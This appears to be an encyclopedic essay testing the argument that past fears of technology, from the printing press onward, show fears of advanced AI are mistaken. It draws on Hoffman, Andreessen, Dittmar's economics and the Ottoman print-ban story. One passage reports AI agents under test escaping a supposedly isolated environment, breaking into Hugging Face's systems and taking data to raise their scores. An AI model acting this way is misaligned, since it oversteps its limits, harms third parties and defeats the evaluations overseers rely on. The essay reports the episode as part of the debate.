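# Past fears of new technology, from the printing press onward, and what they tell us about advanced AI

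## What is the argument from past fears, and who makes it?

The argument from past fears is that people feared the printing press, the loom and the telephone, those technologies turned out well, and so fears about artificial intelligence (AI) are probably mistaken too. It is a common reply to warnings about AI. Investors, company heads and newspaper columnists have used it, some of them in September 2026, when several people who build the most capable AI systems asked for slower development. Its fullest statement is the book *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* (January 2025), by Greg Beato and Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of the networking site LinkedIn and an early backer of the AI developer OpenAI.

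Hoffman's argument in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to that book, starts from a list of cases. Critics in the fifteenth century argued that the printing press would spread heresy and misinformation and undermine the authority of clergy and scholars. Critics of the telephone thought it might displace visits in person and make friends too transparent to one another. Critics of the early car said it was destroying family life because bachelors were saving for a Model T instead of marrying, and husbands were divorcing to escape the pressure to consume. Hoffman also lists the power loom and the camera, but says only that such inventions met skepticism and sometimes violence.

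Hoffman gives the most space to automation. In the 1950s, as machines spread through factories and offices, the numbers of bakers, meatcutters, autoworkers and Census Bureau statisticians fell. *Time* magazine reported in 1961 that labor experts expected automation to keep adding to the "permanently unemployed" unless business, unions and government stepped in. By the mid-1960s, congressional subcommittees were holding regular hearings on whether the mainframe computer threatened privacy and free will. Hoffman replies that US unemployment is now lower than it was in 1961, and that personal computers, the internet and smartphones brought an age of individualism and self-determination. A low unemployment rate is evidence against the forecast of permanent mass unemployment, but it doesn't show what happened to the meatcutters or to privacy.

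From these cases Hoffman concludes that technologies which at first seem flawed or dehumanizing "usually end up being exactly the opposite". He judges them by their effect on human agency, which he describes as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". Human capacity is a slightly wider term for what people, alone or together, are able to know, make, decide and do. Hoffman accepts that not every change is a gain. He told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that the car took away some of the freedom to ride a horse down the street but gave people the freedom to go further. He also said that the transition to a technology of this kind is always painful, and that people shouldn't dismiss the debate just because it recurs regularly.

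### The argument and its parts

Hoffman writes as an essayist and does not number his premises. Set out in order, they come to something like this:

1. People met the printing press, the power loom, the telephone, the car and the computer with predictions of disaster or dehumanization.
2. Those predictions usually failed.
3. People fear any important new technology, dangerous or not, so their fear is no evidence of danger.
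4. The technologies they feared ended by expanding human capacity.
5. Advanced AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
6. Therefore the fears about advanced AI are probably mistaken, and it will probably expand human capacity too.

The conclusion has "probably" in it because premise 2 has "usually", so one very harmful technology would not refute the argument, and many harmless ones would not prove it. People who make the argument mostly leave premise 5 unstated. Hoffman knows that his opponents reject it. He reports their view that the warnings are different this time because AI is a different kind of technology, one that already simulates parts of human intelligence and may soon act with complete autonomy. His own advice is milder than the conclusion above. He says that optimists forecast as badly as pessimists (the flying cars of *The Jetsons* never arrived), and he wants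 people to steer AI through iterative deployment, which means releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear in use.

Premise 2 is the track-record claim, premise 3 is the panic claim, and premise 4 is the capacity claim. Writers who use the argument tend not to distinguish them, though any one could be true even if the others were false.

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, a popular version of the argument, includes video games among nine past scares. Its writer says that research has not confirmed the old belief that games produce violent delinquents. If that is right, it adds a case to the track-record claim. It does not support the capacity claim, since a pastime can be harmless without making anyone more able to know or do anything. The panic claim does not follow either, because people might fear only a few technologies, after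 careful thought, and still be wrong about those few.

The capacity claim can be true even if predictions of harm were accurate. The Luddites saw machinery as a threat to their livelihoods. A columnist grants in Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* that machines did destroy livelihoods and devastate communities, though new industries and greater wealth came later. On that account, the Luddites correctly foresaw their own losses, and human capacity still grew.

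The panic claim could be true even if half of all new technologies ended in disaster, because people who fear everything will also fear the dangerous things, and will be right about those. If people are just as likely to raise the alarm over a harmless technology as over a dangerous one, hearing the alarm should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous the technology is. That is a reason to disregard the fear, but to conclude that the fear is "probably mistaken", one still needs the track-record claim or some other reason to think that dangerous technologies are rare.

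### Andreessen and the panic claim

Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), relies on the panic claim far more than Hoffman does. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay the firm published in June 2023, he claims that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic, which he defines as a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. As evidence he cites the Pessimists Archive, a project that documents such panics. An archive of this kind can show that panics are common, but not that they are universal, because nobody collects the inventions that the public met with indifference.

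Andreessen then concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same ones that did enormous good, so a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". He still considers a panic irrational, because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people can no longer deal with the serious ones. But if the concern may be legitimate, somebody has to examine it on its merits, and the history of past fears cannot replace that examination. Andreessen accepts this and spends most of the essay on particular risks.

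### Which fears are at issue

Advanced AI means today's most capable general AI systems and the more capable ones that their developers aim to build. These systems write text and software and answer questions in most fields. Increasingly, they also work as AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose and take actions themselves. People have several different fears about them. One is the loss of skills, as students use chatbots to write their essays and executives use them to write strategy papers. Another is the loss of jobs, along with the worry that a small elite will capture the profits from AI. A third is misuse, above all for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The gravest is loss of human control. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* describes the fear that highly intelligent agents, able to copy and improve themselves, may start to pursue goals of their own. The most extreme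 form of that fear is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The argument from past fears may work against some fears about AI and not others. Worries about skills and jobs have a long history, so they can at least be checked against the record. Andreessen says that every wave of alarm about jobs since the mechanical loom came with the claim that this time is different, and that the mass unemployment never arrived. He also uses the record to argue against fears of inequality, saying that cars, radio and mobile phones all began as goods for the few and reached nearly everyone because their makers earned more that way.

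He concedes that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. His remedies are existing criminal law and the use of AI for defense. He refers to the past here only to note that fire and rocks had bad uses too.

On extinction, Andreessen makes a different argument. His a16z essay cites Prometheus and *Frankenstein* to explain where the fear comes from, but its case against the fear rests on a claim about what AI is. He argues that a program is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, and that to think otherwise is a category error. If he is wrong about that, the fact that electric lighting turned out well does not support his conclusion.

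One older fear, that of machine takeover, does resemble the present one. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a controlled monster that might soon be in control and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". The failure of that prediction is poor evidence about systems that plan and act, because the computers of the 1940s had no means of taking control of anything.

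### The argument in the 2026 debate on slowing down

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment got onto the open internet. Hindustan Times reported that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test, broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the episode in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access at each leading company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt at global coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in his favor.

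Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. On a podcast that month, Ezra Klein asked him about the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang answered that the number had no grounding in science and said of those who predict doom, "Their track record is literally horrible" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess". But Huang has offered no better scientific basis for his own estimate of a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world.

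Huang's version also relies on predictions by people who worry about AI, rather than the predictions about presses and telephones that Hoffman counts. In The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, his example is Hinton's forecast ten years ago that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Huang says AI is now used throughout radiology and there is a shortage of radiologists. Hinton has since admitted that he gave too much weight to image analysis. His forecast was wrong, but it concerned one occupation, and a bad forecast about hospital staffing is weak evidence about whether agents will stay inside their test environments.

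Huang's speeches also contain the other parts of the argument. He made a capacity claim at a conference in September, when he described AI as letting people know everything and do anything, an extension of what the internet had done for searching, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). At a G20 event he compared AI with cars. According to Hong's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (2026), Huang's point was that a technology can become safer as it advances.

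Some people who oppose a slowdown don't argue from history. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in the same weeks that legal and financial consequences would make companies careful. President Donald Trump simply denied the danger, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

Commentators make the argument in a form closer to Hoffman's original. John Stossel, answering Amodei in Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), recalls a forecast that automation would bring 15 percent unemployment and observes that there are now more jobs. He also quotes Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation* and says history shows that technology "has been a friend of humanity". In November the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Rikki Schlott's commentary *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026). Its thesis, also in the headline, is that history reminds us that technology makes lives better.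 The Dossier writer allows that AI could turn out differently, but would bet that it will follow the historical pattern.

### The interests of its proponents

Many of the argument's best-known proponents stand to gain if people believe it. Hoffman discloses his own stake at length. He led the first round of investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019 and sat on its board until early 2023. He has been on Microsoft's board since 2017, cofounded the AI company Inflection AI in 2022, and has invested in other AI companies through the venture firm Greylock. A spokesperson told Goldman that his nonprofit foundation holds his OpenAI shares and that any gains will go to his philanthropic work. Hoffman anticipates the charge that his optimism is hype and replies that he invests because he believes in the technology's benefits. He may well be sincere, but an investor whose optimism came from his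 investments would give the same answer, so the reply is weak evidence against the charge.

Andreessen writes that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI builders as they can. The firm and its two founders are also the largest disclosed donors of the current US election cycle, having given more than $115 million, according to *New York Times* figures cited in Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of Andreessen. Hong points out that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development keeps its pace, though a shift to security against rogue agents would also sell chips. The other camp has interests too. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huang suspects that companies asking for a slowdown want relief from legal liability for harm their products cause.

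Premises 1 to 5 are true or false regardless of who puts them forward. Whether unemployment fell after 1961, for example, does not depend on who owns shares in OpenAI. Andreessen, after calling some of his opponents paid alarmists, concedes that it is not enough to attack people's motives. But a financial interest does affect how far to trust someone's choice of examples. A person with money in AI has reason to list the telephone among feared technologies and leave out the atomic bomb. Neither Hoffman's list nor Andreessen's includes the bomb, though the columnist in Mint cites it as an invention whose risks went far beyond what its makers intended.

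## What did critics of the printing press fear, and what happened?

The printing press is the oldest technology on Hoffman's list. Its critics wrote down their complaints, and economists have since tried to measure its effects on European cities, so readers can check both the track-record claim and the capacity claim against evidence.

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. A printer could arrange the same pieces of type into any text and reuse them hundreds of times. The Italian scholar Benedetto Brugnoli estimated that twenty men could now print more books in a month than a hundred men had copied in a year. Venice gained a press in 1469, when the German printer Johannes of Speyer began work there. According to *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's Venetian monopoly (1469)* (Kostylo, 2008), the city's councillors gave him a five-year monopoly on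 all printing. He died within months, the monopoly lapsed, and the state did not intervene in the trade for the next seventeen years.

### What the critics wrote

Filippo de Strata was a Dominican friar who copied manuscripts at a convent on the Venetian island of Murano. Sometime between August 1473 and December 1474, he wrote a Latin address to the doge, the head of the Venetian republic, asking him to ban printing. Venetian presses had by then issued 176 editions. The historian Alexander Lee reviews de Strata's complaints in *The war against printing*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. Some of the complaints were plain abuse. De Strata called the press a whore and said printers were asses, drunkards and thieves who had come from abroad to put scribes out of work.

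Some of Filippo's other objections are closer to an argument. He thought scribes had prepared their texts carefully because manuscripts were scarce and expensive, while printers competed for quick money and let errors accumulate. Their faulty books then reached people with little education, so men who could barely speak Italian would feel qualified to teach Latin. He also feared that cheap copies of Ovid's love poetry would spread vice. Worse, crude Italian translations of the Bible might lead ordinary people, who had relied on priests to explain scripture, to interpret it themselves and drift into heresy.

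*Litre de stampa son caliginose* (Delloso, 2015), a thesis that draws on texts in Filippo's own hand, describes a further objection. Filippo believed that students absorb a text only by copying it out, so a pupil with a printed book would learn less. People now have much the same worry about students who have a chatbot write their essays.

Some scholars who were friendlier to print also worried about errors. The humanist Niccolò Perotti claimed in 1470 that the books in circulation were so inaccurate that they would have been better left unprinted.

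Johannes Trithemius, a Benedictine abbot, made a milder case in *In Praise of Scribes*, which he published as a printed book in 1494. History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* quotes his main points. He told his monks that writing on parchment would last a thousand years, but a paper book two hundred at most. He also argued that printers would always leave some worthwhile texts unprinted, and that a monk who gave up copying because print was cheap was only hiding his laziness. Trithemius did not want printing to stop. He used printed books to enlarge his abbey's library, and thirty printed editions of his own writings appeared before 1501.

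Delloso argues that Filippo was the first member of the Church to react negatively to printing, at a time when the Church's leading figures welcomed it. The German cardinal Nicholas of Cusa was patron of the first press in Italy, which two printers set up in a Benedictine monastery near Rome in 1465. In 1468, Bishop Giovanni Andrea de Bussi called printing a "holy art". Church control was much more severe a century later. Kostylo quotes a bookseller from Brescia who had lost money on stock that the Inquisition prohibited. He complained in 1568 that "every few days books get banned" and that that year's books would be good only to throw to the fish.

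None of these critics predicted a general catastrophe. Perhaps the most alarming line that people now quote comes from a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon, in England, who, according to Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI*, told his flock, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." Even if the quotation is accurate, the vicar feared for the faith, not for humanity as a whole. Filippo may well have considered heresy worse than any plague, since a friar would believe that it damned people, but he was predicting only that particular readers would go astray. Even if all these forecasts had failed, that would be poor evidence about a forecast of human extinction.

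### What became of each fear

| Fear | Outcome | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Scribes will lose their work | Scribes found customers for decades, then printing took over most public bookmaking | In the long run |
| Books will be full of errors | Printers issued many faulty editions, and some displaced better ones | Yes, at first |
| Lay readers will fall into heresy | Print helped to spread the Reformation | Yes |
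| Cheap books will corrupt morals | No clear evidence either way | Unknown |
| There will be too many books | A glut ruined printers, but readers paid less | Only for printers |
| Paper books will not last | Copies from the 1490s still exist | No |

Scribes kept their work for longer than Filippo feared. Lee writes in Engelsberg Ideas that they were still much in demand decades after the first presses, partly because rich collectors such as Federico da Montefeltro preferred manuscripts. One Cretan scribe, Zacharias Callierges, gave up copying to become a printer and returned to it when his press collapsed. These examples come from the upper end of the trade, so they aren't evidence of what ordinary copyists earned. Scribes did eventually lose the work. By the late sixteenth century, according to *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, printing was the main way of reproducing books for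 the public in much of western Europe, and people wrote by hand mostly for smaller audiences, in letters, ledgers and early newsletters.

Printers were the people in most obvious danger of ruin in the first decades of printing. Complaints that Venice was flooded with books began as early as 1473. Many presses closed after an edition or two, and only ten of the about a hundred printing houses active in the city up to 1490 survived the century. Kostylo mentions a typographer in Padua, Ercole Busca, who killed himself in 1484 because of his debts. Readers benefited from the glut. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500.

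Filippo had a good case about errors. Lee's example is an edition of Ovid that Francesco Dal Pozzo brought out in Bologna about two years before Filippo's address. It was extremely inaccurate, but readers treasured it because it was the first printed edition of Ovid's works. A far better edition appeared in Rome a few months later, but the bad one drove it off the market and it was forgotten.

The moral fears are harder to judge. The Venetian Senate banned or burned some works for the sake of decency, but Lee warns against taking the complaints of senior clergy literally. The enthusiasts' forecasts were hardly more reliable. The Franciscan friar Bernardino da Feltre thought print had shed so much light on the world that people no longer had any excuse for sin.

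Trithemius was wrong, or at least far too pessimistic, about how long paper would last. The Bavarian State Library has a printed copy of his own treatise that is more than five hundred years old, and has put a digital facsimile online.

Hoffman writes that fifteenth-century critics expected the press to bring heresy, misinformation and a loss of authority for clergy and scholars. Heresy did spread, faulty texts did multiply, and the Catholic clergy lost its authority in every city that turned Protestant. The critics predicted rather well on the fears Hoffman lists, so the press is an awkward first example for the track-record claim. It may still be a good example for the capacity claim.

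### Did print expand what people could do?

The supply of books clearly grew. Venetian printers had issued 593 editions by 1480 and more than 4,000 by 1500. Dittmar uses a British Library catalogue that lists 27,873 books printed before 1501. He counts 205 European cities that had acquired a press by then, about one in nine of the cities in his data.

Some of these books taught skills that people could sell. The first known printed mathematics text, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men who expected to work in trade. Between 1480 and 1550, printers published hundreds of merchants' manuals that taught bookkeeping, currency conversion and how to calculate interest. Dittmar also tells of Thomas Platter, who wandered across Europe without money and began school at eighteen. Platter learned Latin, worked as a rope maker to pay for his books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became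 a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer. He is close to what Filippo feared, a man of the wrong class setting himself up as a teacher of Latin. He is also the kind of person Hoffman has in mind when he writes about agency.

Dittmar wanted to know whether the press made whole cities more prosperous. Few cities have usable wage records from this period, so he used population growth as a stand-in. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who came for better wages and opportunities.

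He first compared cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not, allowing for differences in size, ports, rivers, universities, political status and the security of property. From 1400 to 1500, before the press could have had much effect, the two groups grew at about the same rate. From 1500 to 1600, the printing cities grew about 20 percentage points more.

This is suggestive, but a town full of ambitious merchants might attract a printer and then grow because of the merchants. Dittmar therefore used each city's distance from Mainz as what economists call an instrument, something that affects who gets the technology but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome.

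Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects, because the method of making type was a trade secret and travel was expensive. To cast good type, a printer needed a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and Gutenberg's circle guarded the recipe. The first known published account of how to make type appeared only in 1540. Nearly all the printers of the first fifty years were Germans, and most had been apprentices in Mainz or had learned from former apprentices. They set out from Mainz to look for a backer and a market.

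The calculation has two stages:

1. Dittmar estimates how likely each city was to have a press by 1500, given its distance from Mainz and its other characteristics.
2. He then tests whether cities with a higher predicted likelihood grew more between 1500 and 1600.

The first-stage prediction does not use merchants' ambition, so that ambition cannot produce the second-stage result unless it also varied with distance from Mainz. The method fails if being near Mainz helped cities in some way unrelated to printing, so Dittmar looked for signs of this. He found that distance from Mainz had no significant link to a city's growth, size or chance of having a university in the period before the press spread. When he replaced Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, the supposed effect of printing was statistically insignificant each time.

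With the Mainz method, the printing cities' advantage is estimated at 78 percentage points. People usually quote 60, the figure Dittmar gives in the article's abstract and in his VoxEU summary. Both figures are imprecise. Dittmar measures growth as ln(population in 1600 / population in 1500), and his estimate on that scale is 0.58 with a standard error of 0.29, so the usual 95 percent interval runs from an advantage of about 1 percent to one of more than 200 percent. We can be fairly confident that the effect was positive, but much less confident about its size.

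In *Rethinking “Distance From”*, Zhao (2023) also challenges the method directly, disputing the assumption that distance determined who had access to the technology. Her placebo tests and simulations indicate that "distance from" variables often produce false results that look significant. Dittmar's own placebo tests came out as he hoped, which is some defence, but they covered only five cities. Zhao's paper is a draft, but its criticism is a good reason to give more weight to the simple comparison's estimate of 20 points than to the estimate of 78.

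Nearly all of the benefit went to seaports, where merchants could use the new manuals in long-distance trade. Among cities without a seaport, those with an early press grew only slightly faster than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. The balanced sample contains only sixteen seaports with an early press.

Population growth is an imperfect measure of human capacity. If a printing city grew by drawing people away from its neighbors, its growth overstates the gain to the region as a whole. Dittmar considers this possibility. Assuming that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them, he attributes between 18 and 68 percent of European city growth in the sixteenth century to printing. Economists who looked for an effect on productivity or income per head across whole economies had found none. There is good evidence that print made books cheaper and gave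 some readers new skills, but whether it made Europe as a whole richer by 1600 is still disputed.

### The Reformation and the religious wars

Martin Luther published his 95 theses against Church practices in 1517. His supporters printed pamphlets in German instead of Latin, and Luther became the first best-selling author. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) also used distance from Mainz to test how much the press contributed. It found that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to turn Protestant. An earlier draft (Rubin, 2012) put the figure at 52.1, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Zhao's criticism applies here too.

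Protestants told laypeople to read the Bible, but any demand for presses this created cannot explain Rubin's finding, because he counts presses that were in place seventeen years before Luther's theses. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, by Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, approaches the question through public mechanical clocks, which took skills similar to those a press required. Towns with a clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and having a press made the adoption of Protestantism more likely. Together, these findings are decent evidence that print was one important cause of the Reformation. But a difference of 29 points leaves much to other causes, and many cities with presses stayed Catholic.

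Filippo would have called the Reformation a disaster, though a Lutheran would have called it a rescue. It is easier to agree that the wars that came with it were harmful. In 1573 and 1574 a Spanish army besieged the Dutch city of Leiden, which lost a third of its population. During the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, parts of northeastern Germany lost as much as 30 percent of their people, and the output of German presses fell by about 80 percent. Dittmar thinks the wars may have cancelled some of the economic benefits of printing. Before adjusting for other differences, the lead of the early printing cities falls from 20 percentage points over 1500–1600 to 7 points over 1500–1800. He adds that the press had helped to spread the beliefs that the armies were fighting over, so one cannot treat the wars as unrelated to it.

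He doesn't estimate what share of the deaths to attribute to print, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Printing helped Protestant belief spread, but princes and generals made their own decisions about war, and the worst of the wars began more than a century and a half after Gutenberg. Filippo had predicted the heresy, but neither he, Trithemius nor Perotti predicted the wars, which were arguably the worst consequence of the press.

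### The press and the institutions around it

Print later gained a reputation for reliability that Filippo would have rejected, and historians disagree about how much of that change the press itself caused. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing was a revolution in communication and that Europe's scientific revolution grew out of it. Blair and Zeghal (2025) write in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* that historians of the European book began to set her argument aside in the early 1990s. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) instead describes a long transformation in which manuscript and print overlapped. Until about 1501, printed books looked much like manuscripts, and printers prepared them in much the same way.

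The evidence from Venice favors the second view, at least on accuracy. Dal Pozzo printed his terrible Ovid with the same technology that Aldus Manutius, a scholar as well as a printer, later used for good editions of the classics. By itself, the press made copies cheap, including copies of mistakes. Kostylo describes how pirated editions full of errors saturated the market for Latin and Greek texts in the early years without regulation.

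Venice then began to regulate printing. From the 1490s the government regularly granted exclusive rights to print particular books, and by 1526 it had issued at least 254 of these privileges. Printers requested them to protect their investment, but the privileges also gave them less reason to rush, which was one of Filippo's complaints, because they no longer had to beat pirates to market. In 1515 the state appointed Andrea Navagero to revise books. His main task was to secure correct editions that would sell, and political censorship was secondary.

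Such rules could also do damage. Legal scholar Ali Ekber Cinar found that in early modern England, people needed money and a direct connection to the technology to influence press regulation (McGill University, *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI*, 2025). He concludes that regulation would end in monopoly and censorship unless a broad range of people took part.

This history supports Hoffman's advice about iterative deployment more than the conclusion that fears of new technology are usually mistaken. Venetians released the press first and dealt with its faults later, which mostly worked for errors in books. But someone had to notice the errors and object before anyone could correct them, and the people who objected in the 1470s were the critics whom defenders of AI now cite as examples of needless alarm.

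### The story of the Ottoman ban

Some defenders of AI also use the press to argue that acting on such fears can ruin a society, citing the Ottoman Empire as their example. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told the story at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In his version, calligraphers asked Sultan Selim I to protect their jobs, religious scholars warned of fake copies of the Quran, and advisers suggested banning the press and waiting to see what it did to other societies. He said the resulting ban, in 1515, lasted two hundred years and made the Middle East lose its lead in learning. According to IMD, he said on another occasion, "Today we are still paying the price."

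Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also used this story. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech fair in Paris he recalled how the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the press, and called people who would block AI because they consider it dangerous "medieval obscurantist". According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he also compared a US decision to keep foreigners from using two Anthropic models to a ban on printing. He made the same comparison, without mentioning the Ottomans, in a speech at the United Nations transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). The comparison depends on LeCun's view that today's language models are a way of spreading knowledge that already exists.

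The Ottoman ban on printing probably never happened. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the claim that two sultans had outlawed printing back through the books that repeat it. European writers started it in the early modern period, Ottoman authors picked it up in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. Blair and Zeghal report that it originated with a single European traveler. Schwartz found nothing to support it in the surviving official documents. In her abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print*, she argues that European scholars already considered the Ottomans inadequate and were looking for a reason why they did not print. Egyptian nationalists later used the story to present the arrival of printing in the nineteenth century as the start of a modern era.

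A decree could have existed and been lost, and some reluctance to print was real. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam*, quotes an early European account in which the Turks refuse to print their sacred books because they think printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures. This is an outsider's report of a religious objection to printing certain texts, and it mentions no law. Pearse also notes that the historian John-Paul Ghobrial suggested that one supposed reference to a general ban concerned only non-Muslims who printed in the language of the ruling Muslims.

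Ottoman Muslims took up printing late. Ibrahim Müteferrika, whom the Library of Congress (2023) describes as the empire's first Muslim printer, set up his press in Istanbul in 1727. He had asked for permission to print only non-religious works, such as dictionaries. The empire's chief religious authority approved in a ruling that excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and the interpretation of the Quran. The ruling also appointed three scholars to check the printed books for mistakes and a fourth to oversee the proofreading. This is a documented Ottoman example of technology regulation, and it resembles Navagero's job in Venice more than a ban.

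The religious scholars and calligraphers whom Al Olama blames helped run the presses. Başaran shows that religious scholars revived the Istanbul press more than once after Müteferrika died in 1747. A professor from a religious college was the first director of the new imperial press in 1797, and calligraphers worked on the look of its books to make them appeal to readers used to manuscripts. She finds some friction, but mostly because these men wanted a larger part in printing. Her evidence comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so it cannot show what anyone thought in 1515, but it makes it harder to believe that scribes and scholars were bound to oppose the press.

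Printing did not boom once the Ottoman state permitted it, either. The Istanbul press ran only at intervals for the rest of the eighteenth century, and the first Ottoman city with a lasting printing industry was Cairo, in the nineteenth. Schwartz found that Cairo's printing industry grew out of a flourishing manuscript trade and borrowed its methods, including private commissions. A society with plenty of scribes and established customers for their work may have had less use for the press. If so, lifting a ban in 1515, had there been one, might have changed little.

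Dittmar's findings about Europe do not establish that the Ottoman Empire declined because it lacked print. If he is right, Ottoman cities may have missed some growth. But his Mainz estimates compare cities within economies that had at least one printing city by 1500, so we cannot use them to infer what a press would have done in sixteenth-century Istanbul. Schwartz objects to asking why the Ottomans did not print, because people who ask this usually assume that print would have transformed Ottoman society as it supposedly transformed Europe's.

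## Were fears about writing, novels, radio and calculators right?

Filippo de Strata thought that a pupil with a printed book would learn less than one who copied the text by hand. Plato described a similar worry about writing itself in the *Phaedrus*, around 370 BC. Later critics had similar worries about novels, radio thrillers and pocket calculators. They all feared for people's minds and habits more than for their jobs or lives, and harm to minds and habits is hard to observe. Researchers ran proper comparisons for calculators, at least.

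### Plato's complaints about writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus and promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus expects the opposite. He says that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, so it will help them to be reminded of things but not to remember them. He adds that readers will take in a great deal without a teacher, and will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant of them.

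Socrates then makes two more complaints in his own voice. A written text, like a painting, looks alive but cannot answer questions. Once it circulates, it also reaches people who have no business with it as easily as people who understand it, and its author is not there to defend it.

Writing may have weakened people's memories, as its critics feared. Someone who can look up a poem has less reason to learn it by heart, and few people in literate societies can recite a long epic. But nobody measured Greek memories before and after writing spread, so we don't know how much ability people lost, or whether they simply stopped practising.

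It is harder to say whether writing made people seem wiser than they were. Some readers mistake having read about a subject for understanding it. But plenty of people seemed wise without books, and Socrates spends much of Plato's other dialogues exposing them in conversation. We could blame writing only if we knew that readers overestimate their understanding more often than listeners do.

Socrates was plainly right that a text cannot answer questions. This turned out to matter less than he implies, because a reader can take the question to a teacher, a commentary or another book. (It is also the one complaint that doesn't apply to a chatbot, which will answer almost anything, correctly or not.)

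He was also right that writing would reach the wrong readers. Filippo made the same complaint when he worried about laypeople with cheap Bibles. Whether this was a harm depends on who the wrong readers are. By Filippo's standards, they included Thomas Platter, the rope maker who taught himself Greek from printed books.

So at least two of the four complaints, and probably three, came true. Yet hardly anyone would give up writing, and Plato used it to record the complaints. Even Socrates allows that people may write reminders for themselves for a forgetful old age.

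A technology can weaken a skill and still let people do more. Suppose a merchant used to keep all his customers' debts in his head and now keeps a ledger. He remembers fewer of them, but he can look up what a customer owed ten years ago, and his business partner can check the figure. Writing helps a whole society even more, because people who never meet can add to one another's knowledge.

Writing can make up for weaker memory only if people can look up more than they have forgotten and can use what they find. Thamus doubted that they could. A ledger can replace the memory of a debt, but readers need some understanding of geometry to follow a geometry book, so the book can't replace that understanding. Writing expanded human capacity partly because people kept teaching each other to understand what they read.

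### Novels and radio thrillers

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes how, as novels became popular in the eighteenth century, some critics warned of reading addiction and "reading mania", which they associated with reckless and immoral behavior. The claim went untested because critics had no good way to compare novel readers with similar people who did not read novels. Tastes have since changed, and many parents today would be delighted to find a teenager absorbed in a novel, but that isn't evidence of how eighteenth-century readers behaved.

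There is more evidence about radio. Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, and by the mid-1930s children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. The director of the Child Study Association of America complained in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Crime and horror serials caused the most alarm. Some of the alarm was silly, such as a Melbourne dentist's claim, as late as 1950, that these serials ruined children's teeth by jangling their nerves (*Thrillers Ruin Children's Teeth*, Otago Daily Times, 1950).

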